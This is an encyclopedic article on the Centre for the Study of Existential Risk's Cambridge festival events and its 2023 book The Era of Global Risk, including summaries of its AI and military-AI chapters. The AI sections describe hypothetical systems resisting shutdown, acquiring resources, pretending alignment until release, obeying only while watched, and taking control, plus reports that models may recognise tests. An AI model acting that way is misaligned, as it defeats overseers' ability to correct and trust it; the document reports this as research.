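# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the Cambridge Festival

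## The centre, the festivals and the events on record

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre of the University of Cambridge whose members study threats to humanity's survival and ways to reduce them. They also talk about this work in public, including at the university's Cambridge Festival of Ideas, an autumn event that began in 2008, and at the Cambridge Festival, which replaced it in 2021. The philosopher Huw Price established the centre in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to a lecture notice from the Australian National University. It began with a chance meeting between Price and Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, who said that in his pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project,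 Price recalled how much it impressed him to hear this from someone with his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry. He then introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had already written about catastrophe in *Our Final Century* (2003). The three proposed to study AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Price conceded that some of this could sound like science fiction, but saw that as a reason to bring it into a university. If the risks are real, he argued, there is a further danger that serious researchers will avoid them because of how they sound.

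"Existential risk" usually covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risk*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Silk (2018) used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers risks whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a collapse from which survivors could never recover. CSER's early website used a narrower definition, anything that "threatens the existence of our entire species", as quoted in the forum post *[Link] First talk by CSER*. CSER now aims to make "human extinction or civilizational collapse" less likely, according to its *About us*. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. A nuclear war that killed billions but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential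 one. CSER works on both kinds of risk and uses both terms in its festival publicity. Its 2026 conference had "catastrophic risk" in its name and included sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and health security, according to *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from C2D3, the university's data-science centre.

### The two festivals

According to the Cambridge Festival's history, the university started the Festival of Ideas because its Science Festival was popular with the public and had given staff and students practice in explaining their work. The new festival offered mostly free events in the arts, humanities and social sciences. Its coordinator, Malavika Anderson, said in the university's announcement of the 2013 festival that more than 14,000 people had come in 2012.

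Later editions had a theme and ran for about two weeks in October. The 2018 theme was extremes, and the University of Cambridge advertised over 200 mostly free events between 15 and 28 October. The 2019 theme was change, and the local magazine Cambridge Edition counted 273 events between 14 and 27 October.

In 2020 the university announced that one new festival would replace both the Science Festival and the Festival of Ideas, and it repeated this in January 2021 in *Engaging, inspiring, exciting* (University of Cambridge, 2021). The first Cambridge Festival ran from 26 March to 4 April 2021, during the pandemic, with over 350 free online events. In the university's preview, *Inspiring, engaging, exciting*, Smith (2021) described it as a merger of the two older festivals. The Festival of Ideas thus lost its October dates, and talks on science and the humanities now share one spring programme.

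The size has hardly changed since. Fice (2022), in *Food for thought*, counted 350 events at the second festival, which ran from 31 March to 10 April 2022, and Cambridge Festival's *From political turbulence to online safety* advertised over 360 for 2023. According to *Cambridge Festival*, an entry on an arts-festivals website, the organisers want researchers and the public to debate the university's research, to promote trust in that research, and to encourage young people to go to university and consider careers in research. The last aim is somewhat relevant to what CSER offered in 2025.

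### Festival events with a CSER connection

Four events at these festivals involved CSER as a centre. In 2013, one of its founders spoke at a fifth event, a panel that the university's communications office had organised.

| Date | Event | People named in advance | Organisers and partners | Format | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2013 | Panel on decisions too fast for people to perceive or control | Huw Price, Murray Shanahan, Jonathan Cave, Hermann Hauser | University's External Affairs and Communications office; RAND Europe as sponsor | Evening event, 90 minutes | Free, with advance booking |
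| 16 October 2019 | *AI: Life in the Age of Digital Machines* | None | Researchers from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Discussion | Festival public |
| 21 March 2023 | Launch of the book *The Era of Global Risk* | S. J. Beard, Clarissa Rios Rojas, Catherine Richards and Martin Rees, as the book's editors | CSER | Public lecture | Festival public |
| 2024, day not known | *Existential Risk Dialogues: personal journeys into global catastrophe research* | Haydn Belfield (chair), Cecil Abungu, Nandini Shiralkar | CSER, with guests from the ILINA Program and the Existential Risk Alliance | "Fireside chat" | Festival public |
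| 20 March 2025 | *Exploring Careers in Existential Risk: Making an Impact on Humanity's Future* | None | CSER and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative | In-person talk, one hour | Ages 12 and up, free |

The 2013 panel is the earliest record of anyone from CSER at a Cambridge festival. The Lecture List (2013), a directory of public talks, listed it at Robinson College at 6 p.m. and gave the Festival of Ideas website for booking. The date also falls within the festival's run of 23 October to 3 November, as printed in its programme (University of Cambridge, 2013). Price had founded CSER the year before, and the panel's question, what happens when events move too fast for people to control them, is close to the centre's interests, but neither fact makes it a CSER event.

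CSER took part in the 2019 discussion alongside the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge AI research centre of which Price was academic director. Cambridge Edition named the discussion as a highlight of the festival's technology strand but didn't name the speakers. CSER listed the 2023 book launch in its calendar as a public lecture on 21 March, and the book's publisher, Open Book Publishers, described the launch as part of that year's festival.

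In 2024 the centre tried a format less like a lecture. According to the notice, CSER's *Existential Risk Dialogues* (2024), the event would start with a hopeful scenario for the future, followed by stories from researchers about how they came to work on avoiding catastrophe. Haydn Belfield, then CSER's academic project manager, was to chair. Both guests came from outside the centre and ran programmes that bring new people into the field. Cecil Abungu coordinated the ILINA Program, a fellowship that gives Africans a place to learn about and work on wellbeing today, the prevention of global catastrophes, and the long-term future. Nandini Shiralkar was executive director of the Existential Risk Alliance, a non-profit project that trains early-career researchers and entrepreneurs through a summer research fellowship. In the notice, CSER described itself as "only a small part of a growing global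 community" and did not mention any particular hazard, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

The 2025 careers talk went further in the same direction. It ran from noon to one on a Thursday at Meridian House on Sidney Street, in the centre of Cambridge. CSER hosted it with the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a local group concerned with the same risks. The hosts recommended booking but did not require it. The description in Cambridge Festival's *Exploring Careers in Existential Risk* opens with the question of whether the reader is curious about a career in "preventing human extinction and civilization collapse", then offers an hour on "study and career options in the growing field of existential risk". The festival marked the event as suitable for "Young Adults 12 – 18" as well as adults. This is a standard age band in the programme, so it is weak evidence that the hosts had twelve-year-olds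 in mind, but the mention of study options suggests they hoped for people who had yet to choose a degree. The entry listed the themes as discovery, environment and society.

Between 2019 and 2025, the advertised subject moved from a technology, to a book about global risk, to the people in the field, and finally to how to join them. Four events are too few to prove that this was a deliberate policy. Careers became the announced topic of a festival event in 2025, but the centre's interest in them was not new. One of its partners for a public lecture in 2014 was a student branch of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers with social impact.

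### The other years

Publicity for the remaining festivals contains no CSER event, but the festivals still covered the centre's subjects, and other Cambridge researchers spoke about AI. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Festival of Ideas debates pressing questions about new technology* advertised a 2015 session run by researchers from the university's Psychometrics Centre on the safeguards that AI might need. The 2018 festival had a debate on robots and the future of work. The 2021 highlights in Cambridge Network's *University of Cambridge unveils extensive programme for new festival* (2021) included Henry Shevlin of the Leverhulme Centre on whether artificial beings could suffer.

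The significance of CSER's absence from these sources depends on the year. For 2017, the University of Cambridge's press release *Cambridge Festival of Ideas puts truth under the spotlight* names a couple of dozen of more than 200 events, and Talks.cam's *Cambridge Festival of Ideas 2017* (2017), a list in the university's talks calendar, has only 13 talks. A CSER panel could easily have been on the full programme but in neither source. CSER could also have taken part in 2014 or 2015, for which The Lecture List's *Cambridge Festival of Ideas* gives a few dozen titles without organisers. One of them, *What do we owe the universe?*, might suit a CSER speaker but may be unrelated to the centre. Nothing on record places CSER at the 2016 or 2022 festivals.

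The evidence for 2023 is firmer. CSER's calendar for 7 January to 21 March lists five events besides the book launch, including a workshop on space security and a conference on predictable AI. All five took place before the festival opened on 17 March, so a second CSER event at the festival could only have taken place after 21 March. Cambridge Edition included Rees, another of CSER's founders, among the leading speakers at the festival of 16 March to 2 April 2026, but did not connect the appearance to CSER.

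### Events that are easy to mistake for these

CSER has given many public talks outside the festivals, some of them with similar titles, similar speakers or dates in late October.

The best known is *Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century*, on 26 February 2014. Rees, Tallinn and Price spoke in Lady Mitchell Hall. CSER organised the lecture with the Cambridge student branches of 80,000 Hours and of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. CSER's announcement, *Public Lecture* (2014), said the event was free and open to all without registration, with drinks afterwards. The forum post that reproduced CSER's early definition described the lecture as the centre's first public one. The announcement doesn't mention a festival, and February is outside the Festival of Ideas season.

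A seminar on 26 October 2016 had nearly the same title, *Surviving the 21st Century*, and took place at the time of year when the Festival of Ideas usually ran. Rees spoke again, this time with the economist Partha Dasgupta and two CSER researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bonnie Wintle. But Talks.cam's *Surviving the 21st Century* (2016) lists it in the Cambridge Conservation Seminars, an academic series, and contains no abstract. The physicist Max Tegmark lectured on *Life 3.0*, his book about AI, on 29 October 2017, the last day of that year's festival. That date is the lecture's only link to the festival. Talks.cam's *CSER Public Lectures* lists it in the centre's own series, with a separate booking page and no festival label.

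The Alumni Festival is a different Cambridge event, for graduates and their guests. At one edition, CSER and the Faculty of Philosophy organised a panel on whether our children will share the planet with "non-biological intelligences". According to CSER's *A Conversation on the Future of Intelligence*, Price discussed the question with Hauser, the Cambridge entrepreneur from the 2013 panel; Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and the psychologist Lucy Cheke. The most likely confusion is between the 2023 launch of *The Era of Global Risk* and another Alumni Festival panel, which discussed the same book. According to CSER's *Alumni Festival*, the speakers on that panel were Rees and four others, including Belfield and the CSER researcher Lalitha Sundaram.

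Two more festivals have names that are easily confused with the Cambridge ones. CSER announced that Price and Tallinn would speak "to an audience of thousands" at the Sydney Opera House. The entry for *Human Existence Doesn't Matter (and What is it Anyhow?)* in AusStage, a database of Australian performances, dates Price's session at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas to 30 August 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director for many years, was on the programme for 15 July 2017 at what OxTalks lists as the Oxford Graduate Festival of Ideas. There is no record of him at the Cambridge festivals.

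Most of what is known about the festival events comes from listings, which organisers write beforehand to attract an audience. Listings are good evidence of an event's topic, its intended audience and, when included, its speakers, but they don't show how many people came or what was said. The 2012 visitor figure covers the whole festival and cannot be divided among its events. The university keeps a recording of the 2014 lecture, titled *Existential Risk* and lasting 1 hour 27 minutes, so there is a record of what was said there. For the 2025 careers talk, there is only a paragraph of publicity, without any speakers' names.

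## The 2023 launch of The Era of Global Risk

More material survives from the book launch on 21 March 2023 than from any of CSER's other festival events. There is a film of the panel, and the book, which is free to read online, sets out the speakers' views at length.

### The panel in March

S. J. Beard, a philosopher at CSER and one of the book's editors, chaired the discussion, and Martin Rees made introductory remarks. The three panellists had contributed to the book. Lara Mani, CSER's lead researcher on communications and public engagement, had written about volcanoes and asteroids. Kayla Lucero-Matteucci, a PhD student and research affiliate, worked on military AI and nuclear winter, and John Burden, a research associate, worked on the history of concern about AI. CSER's announcement, *Book Launch*, and the page that now hosts the film, *The Era of Global Risk Panel* (2023), list the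 same names.

The line-up had shrunk since the winter. Before bookings opened on 13 February, the organisers had promised four authors and two further subjects, biotechnology and the governance of science, in the University of Cambridge's *First look at Cambridge Festival 2023* (2023). Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk and wrote the chapter on science governance, would fit both subjects, but the preview doesn't name the four authors.

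CSER's page for the film calls the discussion "engaging, insightful and hopeful", but this text is the event announcement changed to the past tense, so it doesn't report how the discussion went. Neither version attributes a remark to any speaker. The book is therefore the best guide to what the panellists think, though it can't show which of their views they chose to present at the festival. The university later included the panel in its *Cambridge Festival of Film 2023*, a selection of recorded events.

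### The book

The launch took place five months before *The Era of Global Risk* was published. Open Book Publishers' page for the book gives the publication date as 23 August 2023, and CSER announced it a week later in *New Book* (2023). The digital edition is free, and its licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes.

Beard and Rees edited the book with Catherine Richards, an engineer who worked at CSER from 2020 to 2022, and Clarissa Rios Rojas, who works between science and policymaking. Many of the chapters grew out of panels at a 2020 CSER conference, and a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the book's publication. In their *Introduction* (2023), Beard, Rees and colleagues say they wanted educated lay readers, but warn that the material "may not always be for the faint of heart". They describe the book as the first interdisciplinary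 survey of the subject since 2008. Hobson and Beard's *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a companion volume of research texts, followed in September 2024.

CSER advertised 11 commissioned essays. The finished book, Beard, Rees and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), has ten numbered chapters plus a preface, an introduction and an afterword, so the figure either includes one of those three or dates from an earlier plan. The first five chapters are about how to study and manage global risk, and the other five are about particular sources of it.

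| Chapter | Authors | Subject or main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S. J. Beard, Rachel Bronson | 75 years of threats to humanity, and the people who worked to avert them |
| 2 | Sabin Roman | Models of social collapse; outside shocks don't explain a collapse without the internal weaknesses behind it |
| 3 | Lalitha Sundaram | Scientists' own culture and self-governance can make technology safer, alongside regulation |
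| 4 | Natalie Jones | Unjust global systems create risk, as well as individuals and institutions |
| 5 | Sheri Wells-Jensen, S. J. Beard | Disabled and marginalised people are experts in vulnerability and resilience |
| 6 | Lara Mani, Doug Erwin, Lindley Johnson | Volcanoes and asteroids |
| 7 | Luke Kemp | Climate change could be catastrophic, and a small elite bears much of the blame |
| 8 | Kelsey Lane Warmbrod, Kobi Leins, Nancy Connell | Biotechnology is developing faster than the rules for it |
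| 9 | John Burden, Sam Clarke, Jess Whittlestone | History of research on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI |
| 10 | Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci, Di Cooke | Military AI, especially its connection with nuclear weapons |

### An era with an end

The editors' central claim is that humanity lives in an era of global risk. Beard and colleagues argue that policymakers could once concentrate on the risks to their own country, company or community, but now everybody has to take account of threats to humanity as a whole. These threats include global natural disasters and those caused by damage to the environment. Others, such as viruses and cyber threats, spread quickly because the world is so closely connected, and new technologies add destructive powers that did not exist before.

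The editors' evidence for a change over time comes from the World Economic Forum's annual survey of its members and other stakeholders about the risks that worry them. Respondents worried most about terrorism and an influenza pandemic in 2006, and about social and environmental problems by 2022. The editors see this as a long-term shift from external threats to risks that people create for themselves through poor governance, short-term thinking and too narrow a focus on economic productivity. But such a survey measures worry, and the editors say they care more about which risks should worry decision-makers than about which ones do.

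Rees's argument in the preface is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. The Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, and this is the first in which one species can determine the future of the biosphere. For most of history, the worst threats were natural ones such as floods, earthquakes and diseases. Today, Rees writes, people cause or at least worsen the greatest threats, and a disaster in one region will spread through travel, the internet and supply chains. Politicians prepare for floods and terrorist attacks, which are local and may happen while they are in office. They have little incentive to prepare for slower, more global dangers unless voters demand it.

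It is less clear how much harm makes a risk global and catastrophic. Beard and colleagues accept any of three signs: a sudden, widespread disaster that governments and companies together could not control, significant harm on a global scale, or the failure of critical global systems. In their notes, they cite thresholds for significant harm ranging from a million deaths to the loss of a quarter of the world's population, or about two billion people. The death toll from COVID-19 is well above the lowest threshold but far below the highest.

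CSER's publicity for the launch was also hopeful, saying that "with foresight and courage" humanity can bring the era to a close and move on to a future of existential hope, a phrase Beard uses for attending to the good future that people could still shape. The introduction gives the goal as "an era of global safety". Beard explains the reasoning most clearly in *Changing the conversation around Existential Risk*, an essay for the publisher's blog. Beard argues there that the danger depends on how vulnerable people are as well as on the catastrophe itself, so the common assumption that safety means preventing a single event, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, is "only half the story". Societies that have prepared for a major disruption to the food supply, for example, would suffer less from an eruption, a war or a pandemic.

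This is a good argument that people can lower the risk, but a weaker one that they can end the era, because the technologies and close connections that brought it about would remain.

No reviews of the book have come to light, so there is no independent assessment of this claim. The editors acknowledge disagreement in their field and worry about a split between researchers on environmental risks and those on technological ones. In the *Afterword* (2023), Beard places the book in a "third wave" of research. Researchers in the first wave, in the 2000s, mostly shared a commitment to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning. The second wave brought new centres, including CSER, and looser assumptions. Researchers in the third pay more attention to injustice, vulnerability and how one failure leads to another. Beard concedes that others would tell this history differently.

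### Volcanoes and asteroids

The sixth chapter, Mani, Erwin and Johnson's *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023), is a good test of the central claim, because eruptions and impacts are much older than humanity. If the present era is special, the reason can't be that volcanoes exist. Mani and colleagues start from a formula used in research on disasters:

Hazard × Vulnerability (× Exposure) = Risk

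An eruption of a given size is the same hazard as it was 1,000 years ago, but they argue that the risk has grown, mainly because societies have become larger, more complex and more interdependent.

An eruption can do worldwide harm in two ways. One is through the climate. Sulphur gas rises into the upper atmosphere and mixes with water to form droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect sunlight back into space. The air below them cools and harvests may fail. The cooling depends on the amount of sulphur, which doesn't always match the size of the eruption. Most discussion of volcanic catastrophe is about super-eruptions of magnitude 8 or more, which throw out over 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, but Mani and colleagues think that magnitudes 6 and 7 deserve attention too. Tambora in Indonesia erupted at magnitude 7 in 1815, and the next summer in Europe was probably 1–2°C cooler than normal.

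A repeat could be worse, because greenhouse gases are speeding up the circulation of air that carries volcanic material towards the poles. The chapter cites models in which a tropical eruption on Tambora's scale would produce 15% more cooling than in 1815, or as much as 60% more once the oceans' response is included. Mani and colleagues put the cooling at up to 3.2°C worldwide. That figure may be a regional estimate mislabelled as global, because it is exactly 1.6 times the upper figure for Europe in the summer of 1816.

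The other way is through infrastructure, where a much smaller eruption might be enough. Shipping routes, submarine cables, pipelines and air routes converge in a few places, some of them near active volcanoes. In an earlier study, Mani and other researchers identified seven such "pinch points", where even a magnitude 3 eruption could set off failures in one system after another. To illustrate how far the effects of a local blockage can spread, the chapter uses the container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021 at an estimated cost to world trade of $6–10 billion a week.

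An asteroid can also do its worst damage indirectly. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago did most of its killing by changing the environment, including the climate. Mani and colleagues suggest that an object only 100–300 metres across could have consequences comparable to volcanic cooling if it struck a region that grows much of the world's food. Such impacts are rare. The asteroid intervals below are from the chapter, adapted from NASA, and the last row gives the chapter's shortest interval estimate for a magnitude 7 eruption.

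| Event | Likely scale of harm | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 50 metres | Local devastation | 1,000 years |
| Asteroid of 140 metres | Regional devastation | 20,000 years |
| Asteroid of 300 metres | Devastation of a continent | 70,000 years |
| Asteroid of 1 kilometre | Possible global catastrophe | 700,000 years |
| Asteroid of 10 kilometres | Mass extinction | 100 million years |
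| Eruption of magnitude 7 | Climate cooling, possible food shortages | 625 years |

An interval of 625 years means roughly a one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption this century. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021) puts the return period at no more than a few hundred years, so the chapter's figure doesn't look exaggerated. But such an eruption wouldn't necessarily cause a global catastrophe. Civilisation survived Tambora, and the Suez blockage was expensive but not disastrous. Mani and colleagues also acknowledge that volcanic activity only contributed to the ancient collapses that historians have linked to it, and that resilience to smaller disasters seems to be improving. Their case that a moderate eruption could now cause a worldwide disaster is plausible, but it rests on models and analogies because this has not yet happened.

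The two hazards differ greatly in what people can do about them, and the more likely one gets less attention. By 2010 astronomers had found over 90% of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre. Of the estimated 25,000 wider than 140 metres, they find about 500 a year. In July 2019 they noticed an asteroid about 100 metres wide only a day before it passed within 70,000 kilometres of the Earth. With decades of warning, a spacecraft could fly beside an asteroid and slowly pull it off course by gravity. With less time, a nuclear explosion nearby might push it away, though this would involve great uncertainty and difficult diplomacy. NASA has already tested a third method, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid. In 2022 its DART spacecraft hit the small moon of the asteroid Didymos and shortened the moon's orbit by 32 minutes. Governments and scientists also rehearse their response to an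 imaginary impact.

Nobody can yet stop a large eruption, and Mani and colleagues think this is largely why volcanoes have had so little attention. Scientists have monitored only 27% of eruptions with instruments on the ground, and over 80% of the eruptions big enough to affect the climate may be missing from the geological record. Intervening in a volcano remains mostly theoretical, although one project in Iceland plans to drill into a pocket of magma to learn how to predict eruptions better. For now, Mani and colleagues recommend more monitoring, especially near the pinch points, together with sturdier infrastructure, rehearsals and preparation in local communities. They cite planetary defence as the model. One of them, Johnson, is NASA's planetary defence officer, so some of this praise comes from inside the field, but planetary defence does receive more funding and effort than work on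 volcanic risk.

### The same book in September

The book had been out for a month when the Alumni Festival panel took place on 23 September 2023. According to the University of Cambridge's *The era of global risk* (2023), the 45-minute panel was on a Saturday morning at the Sidgwick Site and cost £15 a person, whereas most events at the Cambridge Festival in March were free.

Rees was the only speaker to take part in both events. The other September speakers were Sundaram, Haydn Belfield, CSER's deputy director Jessica Bland, and Constantin Arnscheidt, who studies how small stresses can lead to global catastrophes. All five people at the March event had written for the book, but only Rees and Sundaram had among the September speakers. For the September event, CSER described the book as "a starting point" for a discussion of the complexity of living with global risk. The description still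 included foresight and courage but not existential hope.

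## What the events and the book said about AI

The only CSER festival event on record to deal with AI alone is *AI: Life in the Age of Digital Machines*, the 2019 discussion with the Leverhulme Centre. The only known description is a sentence in Cambridge Edition, which called it a "possibly unnerving" look at "the ethics, trust and humanity of AI systems". That is too little to tell whether the discussion covered catastrophe. The magazine's other AI highlights that fortnight were about society. One session was about what replacing lawyers and judges with AI would mean for democracy, and another was about the good and bad effects of language systems such as speech recognition.

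At the 2023 launch, AI was one risk among several, although two of the three panellists, John Burden and Kayla Lucero-Matteucci, had co-written the book's two chapters on it. The 2024 and 2025 listings don't single out AI. The chapters set out their authors' views in 2023 and were already slightly out of date then, because they discuss language models of the GPT-3 generation.

### From speculation to an academic field

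*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. Its main concept is alignment. A system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole.

They begin with Alan Turing, who admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on thinking machines, but thought conjectures were useful as long as nobody mistook them for facts. The mathematician I. J. Good made the most influential conjecture in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such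 machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge warned that an intelligence explosion might lead to human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil welcomed the prospect of such an explosion and dated it to 2045.

In *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees put both at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their belief to the Christian idea of the Rapture. Burden and colleagues call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody then had a formal framework or any observations to support such large claims.

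In the 2000s, researchers began to use a formal model of an advanced AI as an agent that chooses whatever action maximises its expected score. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a safe superintelligence, though it later turned to the dangers instead. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His best-known example is a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which converts the whole Earth into a factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it. Telling it to make a million paperclips and then shut down doesn't help, because it can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for recounting them.

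The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An off switch is surprisingly hard to add. The chapter describes a 2015 paper in which Nate Soares and other researchers considered how much a machine should value being shut down. A machine that values shutdown too little resists it, and one that values it too much provokes its overseers into pressing the button. An indifferent machine has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

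The third period began around 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought publicity, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, had started to produce systems that researchers could experiment on. More money and people then came into the field. Researchers built simple test worlds for safety problems, in which the leading algorithms of the time did very badly. They also proposed ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, such as breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Burden and colleagues concede that no technique was yet both well verified and likely to work on much more capable systems.

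CSER advertised Burden's subject at the launch as the field's growth into "a fully-fledged science". The chapter supports a weaker claim. Burden and colleagues say that many fundamental problems remain unsolved or poorly understood and that only hundreds of people work on them. Several of the recent arguments they rely on appeared in blog or forum posts rather than journals.

### How AI could escape control

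The argument that the field inherited from *Superintelligence* has three steps:

- Progress will come in a sudden jump and produce a single general, goal-directed system able to dominate the world.
- Almost any goal would lead such a system to catastrophe, because it would seek resources and resist interference.
- Building it will therefore end in catastrophe unless its designers are very careful.

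Critics have attacked most of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out that new technologies usually follow slightly worse versions, so a sudden jump would be unusual. Eric Drexler expected a large collection of limited AI services rather than one general agent. Ben Garfinkel objected to the second step with an analogy to aeroplane windows. Most possible arrangements leave at least one window open, but engineers choose the arrangement with all of them closed. Similarly, most possible AI systems might be dangerous even if the ones people build are not.

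Burden and colleagues reply that catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump, and that companies will want general, goal-directed systems because these earn more money. They are less sure about Garfinkel's objection. Engineers could correct bad behaviour in weaker systems if progress is gradual, but a system's ability to hide its goals might improve suddenly.

The chapter then divides the technical problem in two. The outer alignment problem is that developers can only reward a substitute for what they want. An assistant trained on people's approval can earn more of it by fooling them, and a very capable one could earn the most by making sure nobody ever interferes with its score. The inner alignment problem would remain even if developers could reward exactly the right behaviour. Training might select a system that does the task as intended or one that only pretends to care about it until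 release, and the two would look the same in training.

Combining these two faults with fast or gradual progress gives four scenarios. If progress is fast, one system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over, and it makes little practical difference which fault is responsible. If progress is gradual, many systems take on work in policing, business and logistics. With an outer fault, they reduce *reported* crime and increase wealth *on paper*, while people lose control little by little, with no single point at which the loss becomes irreversible. With an inner fault, the systems obey as long as disobedience would get them shut down. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off one automated failure after another, and people can't regain control.

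Burden and colleagues also mention dangers that don't depend on misalignment, including deliberate misuse and a decline in people's ability to reason together about other threats. They cite a survey in which leading researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

In the chapter, Burden and colleagues quote an estimate of a 5% chance of this happening by 2070, from what they considered the most rigorous evaluation to date. But they also write that AI systems *will* take control once they are advanced enough, unless training methods improve greatly. The two statements are compatible only if such improvement is likely or such systems are a long way off. The forecasting model they cite gave a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2055, and they thought the language models of the time were generally of little practical use.

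That judgement of language models is out of date. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its own models, including the danger that they might automate AI research, the feedback loop Good described. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. This makes the chapter's "decades" of preparation look optimistic, though it isn't an intelligence explosion.

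The inner alignment problem has also become a practical question for companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, but lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the overall risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not that safeguards or training had made them trustworthy, and they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Limited capability is a poor long-term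 reason for reassurance, especially if models are starting to speed up the research that makes them more capable.

### Why drone swarms seemed unlikely to kill a million people

The other AI chapter is about weapons that already exist or soon could. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, in several regions, within a few years. They ask whether military AI could cause such a catastrophe by itself or only in combination with something else.

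Lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human operator, get most of the public attention. A survey found 49 such systems already in service in 2017. According to the chapter, terrorists and states probably could not kill a million people with these weapons in the near term. Terrorists would struggle to prepare an attack on that scale without anyone noticing. States have the resources for one, but they also have other weapons that would work at least as well.

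The physicist Anthony Aguirre had argued that swarms could be cheap. He assumed that a drone costs $100, that half the drones miss and that delivery doubles the price, so an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compare this with an American B61 nuclear bomb, which costs about $4.9 million without the aircraft, and conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. Supply is a more serious obstacle, because a million casualties would take two million drones on Aguirre's assumptions, and a 2019 forecast expected militaries to buy only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

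This is the part of the chapter most likely to be outdated, since the forecast predates the drone war in Ukraine. People were already buying about five million consumer drones a year in 2020, and Maas and colleagues themselves accepted that a catastrophic attack could become possible if all that manufacturing capacity went into weapons. They also did not rule out some less studied possibilities, such as drones that carry biological agents or that a government uses for genocide against its own population.

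### Where AI meets nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues think AI is much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals already have the destructive power that an autonomous swarm would have to supply itself, so AI only has to make their use more likely. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. According to some climate models, smoke from even 100 bombs on cities could block sunlight, ruin harvests and put two billion people at risk of starvation, though other scientists dispute these models.

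A nuclear war could start in several ways. One state might attack deliberately because AI has given it an advantage, or seems to have. Leaders might also launch by mistake because of false information, a third party might trick two rivals into fighting, or human and technical faults might combine to cause a launch that nobody properly decided on. The chapter describes six ways AI could contribute to nuclear war.

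| Route | How it could lead to nuclear war | Assessment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that authorises launches or selects targets | A false alarm or chain of faults causes a launch | Few states seem interested, and reliable training data is scarce, but nobody can rule it out |
| Faster conflict | Leaders have less time to think, or misjudge a rival's AI | Possible even if nobody has deployed the AI they fear |
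| AI in supporting systems, such as power grids | A fault spreads to nuclear command | Indirect but real |
| AI-generated disinformation | Leaders can't tell what is happening, or a third party deceives them | Researchers have only begun to study it |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | A state mistakes an attack on conventional systems for one on its nuclear forces | No evidence that states use such weapons systematically; AI may help defenders too |
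| Wider military use of AI | Drones that track submarines make a first strike look feasible | A perceived advantage may be enough to cause a crisis |

The chapter doesn't rank these routes, but it expresses the most doubt about the first, the one closest to popular fears. American defence officials had said that a human would always take part in nuclear decisions, and Chinese military programmes did not appear to focus on automated launch. But there is a partial precedent in Perimeter, a Soviet system that, once switched on in a crisis, could launch the country's arsenal semi-automatically if sensors detected an attack and contact with the Kremlin was lost. A few human operators remained involved.

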